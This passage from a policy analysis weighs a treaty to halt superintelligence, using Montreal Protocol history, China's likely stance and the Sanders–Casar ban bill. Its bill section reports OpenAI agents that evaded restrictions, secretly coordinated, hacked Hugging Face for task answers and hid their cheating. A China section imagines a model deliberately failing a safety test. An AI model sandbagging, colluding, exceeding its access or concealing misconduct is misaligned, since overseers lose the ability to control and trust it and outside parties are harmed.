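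European producers suspected DuPont of a secret breakthrough in substitutes and accepted limits only reluctantly, so the first agreement was mild. It required a freeze, then a 20% cut, then a further 30% cut by mid-1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported. Falkner (2005) calls the agreement only a partial solution and attributes much of the later progress to business, including the companies that used CFCs.

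In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. DuPont announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs altogether, and in June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont gained less than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for DuPont's substitutes, and Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the replacements. An AI company thinking of supporting a treaty for commercial reasons would have to consider that legislators might later take away the benefit.

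### What brought China in

The 1987 text gave developing countries a reason to join and a penalty for staying out. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They then had to list products containing CFCs that they would also stop importing from non-parties.

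China refused to sign at first. An official at its environment agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would go on producing CFCs because modernisation was irresistible. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the treaty's terms for developing countries.

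Chinese ministries disagreed about whether China should join. According to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, the chemical ministry worried about its newly built CFC plants, and the State Planning Commission worried about economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the trade ban would close foreign markets to refrigerators made with CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China would join only if the treaty guaranteed money and technology. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund in 1989, and India, which also expected its CFC production to grow quickly, supported them.

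At the London meeting in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China ratified in June 1991. Zhao and Ortolano regard the fund as the main reason it ratified, along with China's wish to look like a responsible power and its environment agency's ambition for a bigger role.

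China struggled to comply at first. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65% above. Zhao and Ortolano blame inexperienced managers in Beijing, who had not involved local environment offices. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received nothing from the fund, and many did not know that it or the CFC limits existed. After Beijing gave local offices a role in 1997, China met its first binding limits on time.

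### The CFC-11 episode

Foam manufacturers later caused another problem. The protocol required all parties to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists measuring the gas in the air reported that global emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, probably because someone was making it again.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. The study used frequent air samples from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the concentration of CFC-11 rose above its background level when the wind blew from a polluting region. The researchers used computer models of the weather to work out where that air had been, and combined many such peaks to estimate how much each region was emitting. According to Eos,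 eastern China was emitting an extra 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase.

Air samples could not show which factories were responsible. Campaigners and journalists had already found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11, and the authorities closed some illegal plants. Emissions from eastern China then fell by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level, to around 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019. They had been 7,200 tonnes a year before the rise. Researchers based these estimates on measurements from the same two stations and four separate modelling systems. They found no sign of a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

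This result is encouraging for the Protocol because outsiders detected a violation without entering China, and the violation largely stopped. But nobody reported the rise for five years, and locating the source of much of it took another year. A large part of the illegal production never showed up in the measurements because the gas was still trapped in foam. Eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more of the trapped gas in 2019 than before 2013. The team could trace the Chinese emissions only because two stations happened to be downwind. The scientists wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the monitoring network had gaps elsewhere.

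Beijing also had little reason to protect the culprits, who seem to have been private companies saving money on foam. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a government can police its own companies than of whether it would give up a secret project of its own, and a halt treaty would require governments to do both. Under the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft, officials would have to find many small owners of chips, and Beijing had trouble even telling small foam manufacturers about the rules.

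### What advocates of an AI treaty take from it

Scher cites the Protocol, like the Cold War treaties, only to show that a halt has some precedent. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international body to develop advanced AI, cites it to support the idea that national moratoria could grow into a treaty. In a forum post, Baxter calls for a treaty modelled on the Protocol to cap training runs. The argument relies on the fact that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, much as a few chemical companies controlled the supply of CFCs.

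The history gives some support to starting with national laws, because the prospect of strict American rules helped turn DuPont into a supporter of a treaty. But the American aerosol ban alone did not lead other major producers to stop. For years it mainly moved business to Europe, and an agreement came only after the discovery of the ozone hole. The United States could afford to lose some sales of spray propellant in the meantime, but it would be much less willing to lose its lead in AI.

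*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available alternatives, and payments to countries that would otherwise lose out. It notes that, compared with ozone protection, AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. How much these differences matter depends on which part of the Protocol an AI treaty would copy.

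### How far the analogy holds

Refrigerators without CFCs keep food just as cold, but superintelligence has no comparable substitute, because the capability its developers want, far beyond that of people, is also what makes it dangerous. The nearest alternatives are existing models and specialised systems, both of which MIRI's draft would allow. A halt might suit the leading AI companies in one respect, since they could keep selling their current models without paying to train the next ones or worrying that a rival would overtake them. But investors have valued these companies on the expectation of much more capable AI. DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could give them up, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no large business besides AI.

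Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to find and ally with companies that would gain from a rule, forming a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Makers of verification equipment, makers of specialised AI, and companies that have fallen behind might gain from a halt, but none of them has as much influence in its industry as DuPont had in its own.

The AI industry is also far larger. Scher compares the $10 billion CFC market with Nvidia's stock market value, which sets sales against the price of a whole company. He puts the real difference at about 30 times. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market in 1988 lower, at $2.7 billion a year, or about $7 billion in today's money. Nvidia alone sold $130 billion of products in the year to January 2025, nearly 20 times as much, and has grown quickly since. AI companies can therefore spend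 far more on lobbying than CFC producers could.

Governments signed the Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole, so advocates can fairly say that a treaty need not wait for certainty. The strongest evidence came from research flights over Antarctica around the time of the signing. But both sides of the ozone dispute accepted that measurements could settle it, and within months measurements largely had. Nobody knows of a measurement that would settle whether a future superintelligence would escape control, and the most convincing evidence might come too late.

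Washington also did not need to trust other governments before it gave up CFCs. The EPA estimated that phasing them out would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars and bring it trillions in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the United States had acted alone. Trust is the hardest problem for a halt treaty because, in the payoff example used earlier, a government that halts while its rival races does worse than one that races too.

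CFCs had some military uses, but armed forces could replace them. *Case Studies of Successful CFC Elimination* describes a US centre that works on missile guidance systems, where a tiny residue can affect a missile's aim. The centre switched to other cleaning methods and virtually ended its dependence on ozone-depleting chemicals. Armed forces that gave up superintelligence would lose a possible decisive advantage and have no substitute for it.

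The last difference is how much cheating each treaty can tolerate. The extra CFC-11 from eastern China equaled about 2% of peak world emissions of the gas, and the ozone layer could withstand it. A hidden 1% of the world's AI chips could be enough for a banned training run, and chips release no gas that would reveal them.

### Tools an AI treaty could borrow

The Protocol's trade measures would be the easiest part to apply to an AI treaty. MIRI proposes something similar, though it does not cite the Protocol. Coalition members would refuse to import AI services from non-members and would deny them chips. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. This could work well on a country that needs American or Chinese technology, but it would do much less to bring in the United States or China. The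 United States already restricts chip sales to China, so a threat to withhold chips would have less force, though it could offer to relax the restrictions if China joined.

Another provision deals with countries' fear of committing first. The Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. An AI treaty could wait until the United States, China, and enough other countries to cover most of the world's advanced chips had ratified it. But the clause must not name too many countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 specific states to ratify, and it has still not entered into force 30 years after it opened for signature.

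Side payments worked on China because the costs of switching were modest and calculable. UNEP puts the Multilateral Fund's support for India, the other large holdout, at about $345 million. Nobody could calculate what superintelligence would be worth to Beijing or Washington, and a leader who expected it to bring world dominance would hardly accept money instead. Payments might still persuade smaller countries. They might also help with researchers. MIRI wants the coalition to fund safer work for people who used to develop frontier AI.

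The way the fund paid China may be a more useful precedent than the amount. From the late 1990s it approved plans for whole industries and released the money year by year, provided China met its annual targets. An AI coalition could likewise release chips or computing time in stages, as inspectors confirmed compliance. But in December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short for eligible projects, and Chinese officials worried that rich countries would lose interest and stop paying. Beijing would have at least as much reason to doubt that the next American president would keep delivering chips.

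Phased duties could ease China's fear of being stuck in second place. Under a grace period like the Protocol's, the United States would stop first and China could keep training until its models matched the American ones, which might take six to nine months on recent estimates of the gap. China would then stop too, at the same level. No existing blueprint proposes this, and an American president would find it hard to defend. Inspectors would also have to judge when the models were equal. Until then, China would be doing the training that the treaty was meant to end.

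The Protocol also made its limits easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority of the parties could speed up cuts to chemicals already covered if those parties represented enough of the world's consumption, and the decision bound every party without new ratification. Governments could similarly start an AI treaty with a cap near the size of the largest existing training runs and lower it as their confidence grew. But Washington and Beijing might not accept being outvoted on limits that affected them most. A gradual start would also be riskier than it was with CFCs, because the ozone layer can recover from a few more years of emissions, but a superintelligence built while the cap was still too high could make later reductions irrelevant.

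## A Narrow Path in China: what Beijing might accept

China joined the Montreal Protocol once other countries offered money and technology, then took years to make its own factories comply. A halt treaty would also require Beijing to want the agreement and to enforce its terms on companies and local governments that might prefer to ignore them.

In June 2025 the non-profit Apart Research held a competition with ControlAI to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. One participant studied how the plan would work inside the Chinese state and argued that it makes four assumptions that don't fit China: that regulators can act independently, that local officials carry out national policy, that companies police themselves, and that a government that has signed will keep wanting to comply.

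### Regulators who answer to the Party

*A Narrow Path* calls for national AI regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The study's author doubts that a Chinese regulator could use such powers against the wishes of the Communist Party or of a company it favours. The regulator might first overlook a slightly under-reported training run, then a model that deliberately did badly on a safety test. Eventually a company might be close to superintelligence, with the regulator either unaware or helping to hide it.

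The study's examples come from electricity and finance. China set up a separate electricity regulator in the early 2000s, but the state planning commission kept control of prices, and in 2013 the government merged the regulator into another agency. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised China's financial regulation in public. In the study's interpretation, the central leadership pushed the regulators to stop the sale.

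The electricity regulator was too weak to do its job, but in the Ant case regulators stopped one of China's most powerful companies within about ten days of a speech. A government that can do this can presumably stop a training run too. The regulators' lack of independence matters most if the leadership itself decides to cheat, because no Chinese regulator could then stop it.

Enforcement is also uneven. The study cites a 2025 report on AI safety in China, which found that the internet regulator and the science ministry enforce AI rules in selective campaigns. That may be enough to keep most chatbots within the censorship rules, but a limit on training needs steady enforcement because a single missed training run could defeat it.

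The study suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a better model. There, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside two Chinese agencies. Both agencies sit inside Party-led ministries, so they are not independent, but outsiders can check some of the technical facts. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, decides which civilian plants to offer for inspection. A halt treaty would have to cover sites that Beijing would rather not open to inspectors.

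This first objection applies mainly to ControlAI's text. MIRI's draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors at the data centres, so it could work without an independent Chinese regulator.

### Local officials and company boards

The second objection is that local officials may not enforce the treaty, a problem for any treaty that China would have to enforce across its territory. Beijing rewards local leaders for growth and investment, so they have a reason to protect the companies that provide both. During the 2013–2017 air pollution campaign, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Much of the illegal CFC-11 came from the same two provinces.

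AI companies and data centres appeal to local governments for the same reasons steelworks did. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built up a large cloud-computing industry. An official who wanted to protect such a business could delay an inspection or pass on only selected information. "A Narrow Path in China" suggests that a treaty body could offer local governments equipment and training, which would help them comply and let the body monitor them. The treaty would then not have to say that anyone distrusted local governments.

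A more direct remedy is tighter central control. The study cites research that links greater Party involvement to more open regulation of food safety. But tighter control would make compliance depend even more on a few leaders in Beijing, and the author is unsure whether a treaty should encourage it.

*A Narrow Path* also takes examples from Western medicine and nuclear power, where companies maintain review boards and compliance departments partly because they fear lawsuits. The study's author argues that liability is weaker in China and that internal oversight there often has little power. The retailer Pinduoduo, for example, distributed apps that exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps. In the study's scenario for AI, a company uses smuggled chips to train several models, each below the legal limit. Its own committees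 approve the models, which it then merges into a far more capable system.

A treaty could count the computation used for every part of a merged model, but inspectors would first have to know about all the parts. The study acknowledges that this problem could arise in any country. The same is true of two other gaps it identifies: Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close to the performance of much larger Western models with less training, and a finished model can perform better if it uses more computation on each question. Both gaps weaken any treaty that relies on a training threshold.

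China's Communist Party has committees inside technology companies and research institutes, a tool that Western governments lack. The study suggests that these committees could help enforce a treaty. They might do this well if the leadership wanted compliance, but they could help hide violations if it didn't.

### Keeping China in the agreement

The study predicts that the fourth problem, a change of mind in Beijing, will be the hardest. China still struggles to make the best chips in large numbers, so losing foreign suppliers over a violation would hurt it. That penalty shrinks as its own industry improves. The study cites three states that left agreements when their interests changed: North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The study acknowledges that Washington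 could leave a halt treaty for the same reason.

To keep China in the treaty, the study recommends offering rewards from the start, including advanced chips with built-in controls, a senior role in joint research and a share of the profits from any safe and very valuable AI. A country that stayed out or cheated would face sanctions. Another entry in the same competition, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, also concluded that the plan needed more incentives for states to sign, and a reviewer agreed that the first phase lacked them.

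Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on the China study, but ControlAI does not seem to have answered the study publicly. The international institutions in the plan's second phase are a partial answer, but they come after the first national bans, and Beijing would want to know what it was getting before it stopped its own companies.

Foreign chips offered as a reward would also lose value to China as its own chip industry catches up. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China technology researcher Kyle Chan says that American export controls are slowing Chinese AI companies now but have also strengthened Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips.

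### Deals with a stronger party

Beijing would still have political reasons to refuse a better text. Tong Zhao, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *View From Beijing* (2020) that China has long suspected arms control is a concession the strong impose on the weak. He was writing about nuclear weapons, and added that Beijing was confident of outcompeting Washington in the long run. McGuire reports the same confidence about AI.

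Chinese experts also doubt that verification can catch cheating by the more technologically advanced side, and they fear that inspectors will spy, according to Zhao's *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020). Zhao attributes some of this scepticism to inexperience, since China has negotiated and carried out few arms control agreements. Both worries apply easily to AI. American companies are ahead, and if a treaty relied on secure chips designed in America, Chinese engineers would have to confirm that the chips had no backdoors.

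The older memory of the "unequal treaties" may make this worse. After losing the First Opium War, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, which gave Hong Kong Island to Britain, opened five ports to British trade and required China to pay an indemnity. Later treaties gave foreigners control over Chinese tariffs and exempted many of them from Chinese law. Zhao thinks this history has made officials wary of agreements that might slow China's development or keep it in second place, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an Economist article published just before the May 2026 summit.

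MIRI's draft could be compared to the unequal treaties of the 19th century, because it would put foreign inspectors on Chinese soil and freeze China's disadvantage in chips. Its defenders could answer that the duties are mutual and that China would get the same veto as the United States, neither of which was true of those earlier treaties. That is a good legal answer, but a Chinese leader might still think the same rules were unfair because China would start from a weaker position.

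More recent events have added to the distrust. When the United States left the INF Treaty, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in a Chinese military newspaper that Washington keeps only the treaties that serve its interests, as an article in War on the Rocks reports. Many in China believe that American talk of AI safety conceals an attempt to contain Chinese development, according to a commentary in China-US Focus. The Economist article says some Chinese fear that a request for safety data may be a trick to obtain technical secrets.

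These suspicions affected the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but China sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026). People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until that happened.

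Access to chips might do the most to bring China into a treaty, but the Carnegie analysis advises Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety promises. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, agrees. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that real progress on safety takes sustained effort, which a government will not make if it acts only as a concession. Both were discussing official talks. Their objection is weaker against a halt treaty, because inspectors can check whether a company has stopped training, whatever its government's motives are. But chips supplied as a reward would make a later violation more dangerous.

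Some American hawks worry instead that Beijing would be too keen to sign. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China strongly favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make American companies obey. The red-team study gives some support to the claim about unequal compliance, since Chinese enforcement is selective. But a government hoping to trap Washington in an agreement would probably have been more willing to discuss one in Geneva. China may instead prefer broad international principles that nobody verifies, which would bring it diplomatic credit without constraining it much.

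### What officials have said

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists that suggest a willingness to cooperate. MIRI wants a halt treaty and chose the quotations to support its case, so they show the most encouraging side of the record. The official statements in its collection include these:

| Date | Source | What the statement called for |
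|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | Rules on AI development and a human ability to stop AI at critical moments |
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry | Talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI |
| November 2024 | Xi Jinping, with Joe Biden | No AI control over nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | Rules negotiated through the UN to prevent reckless competition |
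| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | A global governance framework as soon as possible |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control |

Xi's 2026 speech is the most useful to advocates because he named the danger that motivates the treaty drafts, loss of control. None of the statements in the table includes a call for a halt. The Economist article reports that Chinese diplomats have floated "pausing" AI development, which comes closer, but the article gives no terms.

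The statements also show that Beijing wants a different kind of agreement, negotiated through the UN, in which the West would share AI technology with poorer countries. MIRI would start with two governments, each with a veto, which is closer to the bilateral approach American officials prefer. If Beijing accepted MIRI's arrangement, it would gain power but might have to explain to developing countries why it had settled their access to AI with Washington.

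China's arms control white paper of November 2025 was the first to include a chapter on security in emerging fields, among them AI, cyberspace and outer space. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, expects China to be more active on arms control as a result. But Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggested to The Economist that China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. DeepSeek's documents for its V4 model, released in April 2026, left out safeguards that are common at American companies. This may mean only that one company gives safety a low priority, though Beijing allowed it to.

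### Scientists who fear extinction

Chinese scientists' warnings are much closer to the advocates' own. Some of China's leading researchers began to express concern about advanced AI around 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In 2021 Wen Gao, who directed a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ways to control it. AGI means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

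Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. In April 2026 he appeared in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. The Economist reported that Zeng and Xue called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

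All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute. It brings together existing research institutions and is not a regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats its creation as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Chinese and American experts have also continued unofficial talks on loss of control and other dangers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Participants in such talks told The Economist that they often lacked the technical experts needed for agreement on standards.

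These scientists have better access to officials than most American critics of AI have had in Washington, but that access may not give them much influence. Zhao observed in 2020 that Chinese arms control experts were scattered and had little say, and that nothing would move forward without the top leadership's approval. The same is probably true of AI. If Xi were persuaded, the scientists' arguments could become policy quickly. Until then, their warnings show only that Beijing has heard the case for a halt.

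### From testing models to stopping them

China has already shown that it will impose rules on its AI companies. Sheehan describes a system, built over the past four years, that requires companies to register and test models. Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. The first rules were meant to protect censorship. Later ones cover companion chatbots and labels on AI-generated content, and regulators are starting to address AI agents. Sheehan thinks the system has not dramatically slowed innovation.

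A halt treaty would require controls on AI development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but exempt systems that a company develops and does not release. Superintelligence could be dangerous during development, so regulators would have to know about a training run before it began and be able to forbid it. They could build on the existing registration system, since companies are used to reporting to them, but they would need new legal powers and much better information about chips.

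Both governments would also need a new institution, or at least a new arrangement between existing ones. Neither has a body with both the ability to test models and authority over national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). In China, this could delay even a treaty the leadership wanted, because the ministries that promote AI and those that protect state secrets would both have to give something up. Chinese ministries argued for years over the Montreal Protocol, which required much less of them.

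### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Chan disputes the assumption, common among American opponents of a halt, that China is racing to build superintelligence first. In the Brookings discussion he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but do not share the American companies' fixation on AGI. They want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser on technology, added that China's government and laboratories are focused on applying AI, while American laboratories are pursuing AGI.

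Government policy fits this description well. In August 2025 the State Council set adoption targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Economist reported that Chinese experts tend to compare AI to nuclear power more than to nuclear weapons. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) contrasts the American story, that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, with a very different account he heard from an AI expert at a leading Chinese university.

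Some evidence points the other way, mostly from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is aiming for AGI. Official language is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

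Edelman also thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into Chinese policy than American policy, where he sees it more as an after-the-fact justification. Another commentary from China-US Focus notes that Beijing has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but both countries fear falling behind and are spending more on their armed forces as a result.

On this evidence, the Chinese government is trying hard to keep up in AI but has probably not made superintelligence a national goal. But a Chinese company could still build a superintelligence without the government having planned it, as American companies are trying to do now. Beijing might also change its aims quickly if it believed an American superintelligence was close.

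A government that cares less about superintelligence should find it easier to give up. In the payoff example, where winning a race was worth 10, the danger threshold for a mutual halt was about 9%. If Beijing valued winning at only 2, the threshold would fall to about 2%. But a government that wants AI for economic growth may lose more from a halt. If lost growth made a mutual halt worth −3 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 5%.

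How much growth China would lose depends on the treaty's terms. Under MIRI's draft, factories and hospitals could keep using existing models, so China would probably lose more growth from the limits on chip research than from the limits on AI development. Beijing might reject the draft over the chip research limits even if it were willing to renounce superintelligence.

A halt could even suit China's economic strategy. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can keep frontier models under political control, it may concentrate on putting "good-enough" AI into machines and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages. Freezing frontier training would leave the two countries to compete over who could make better use of existing models. Edelman and Chan both see the use of AI across the economy as China's priority, and an American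 president would also notice that a halt could suit China's strategy.

### Terms that might suit Beijing

Sheehan thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers for its own reasons while the two exchange information about threats and ways of testing models. The official dialogue agreed after the May 2026 summit could do some of this. The Economist article describes a slightly more ambitious step, in which both countries would use the same safety tests but keep the results to themselves. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but neither country would know how the other's models had performed.

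A halt would require Beijing to accept limits while it is behind, and Zhao's work on nuclear weapons shows how hard such limits are to design. Zhao wrote that China could accept parity with the United States, but that Washington could not. He proposed a single limit on launchers for both long-range systems and land-based medium-range missiles. The United States had more of the first and China had more of the second, so their totals would be similar. A combined limit would be harder to design for AI, because the United States leads in both models and computing power. China is ahead in robots and other physical uses of AI, but a treaty against superintelligence has little reason to limit those.

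Zhao considered it politically unacceptable for Chinese leaders to seem to enter arms talks under American pressure, so a joint proposal would have a better chance than an American text given to Beijing to sign. He also recommended inviting Chinese experts to watch mock inspections, and advised Washington not to press for intrusive inspections until these exchanges had built some trust. In the meantime, he preferred limits that each side could check with national technical means, such as satellites. MIRI's draft, however, would need inspectors in China's largest data centres almost from the first day. If Zhao's advice holds for AI, Beijing would be more likely to start with a cap on data centres large enough for satellites to see.

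## The Sanders–Casar bill: lobbying and the politics of a ban in the United States

If China's leadership accepted a treaty, its legislature would approve it, but an American president would have to persuade Congress, which has passed very little AI regulation. The boldest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and released in full on 23 September. The bill would bind only developers in the United States, but it would commit the US government to seeking a worldwide ban.

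### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

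| | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers in the United States | The United States, China and every other party |
| Large training runs | Paused from 10²⁵ FLOP, then allowed under a charter | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Superintelligence | Banned permanently | Banned until researchers can build it safely |
| Enforcement | A new US department | American and Chinese inspectors |

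People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

A system would count as superintelligence if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording about destruction is very close to MIRI's *Tentative Draft*. The sponsors' summary of 3 September set a lower bar for cognitive performance, covering AI that could match people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that description.

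The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. This could affect existing models too. In July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got around their restrictions and secretly coordinated with each other, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a task, then tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If that counts as deceiving people, the ban would cover the models involved.

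The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the department's leaders. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, while one who liked it could take years to appoint leaders and write rules. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain either way, but the government would have to decide when a system had come too close to being superintelligent.

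The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors also want to use export controls to stop other countries from building it. The two methods may conflict, as they did at the Geneva talks in 2024.

The bill had no number when its sponsors released it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

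### Support and opposition

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled. Democrats won control in November, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), but they do not agree on a ban. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so some of the party's left will probably support the bill. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the launch by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", both of which a government could accept without stopping any training run.

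Other Democrats oppose even slowing AI development. In February, Sam Liccardo, a congressman from California, argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slower innovation would ensure that China wrote the rules for the next century. He was responding to Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres. Sanders introduced the moratorium as a bill in March, and by June it had only been referred to a committee, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

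Some Republicans also want limits on AI, though much milder ones. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department test advanced systems. The department would have to look for AI that matches or exceeds people in most domains and might change itself to escape control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Senate had not debated the bill by June 2026. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill for voluntary standards on AI agents, Common Dreams reported. The Trump administration has been hostile to Sanders's approach. When he called for international cooperation at a spring event with two Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global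 standard.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said a "more measured approach" was needed. Three weeks earlier, in the Washington Examiner article *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, he had urged Trump and Xi to reach a strong international agreement on AI. So someone who wants a deal with China may still oppose a ban at home.

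Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The think tank ITIF (2026), whose funders include large technology companies, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

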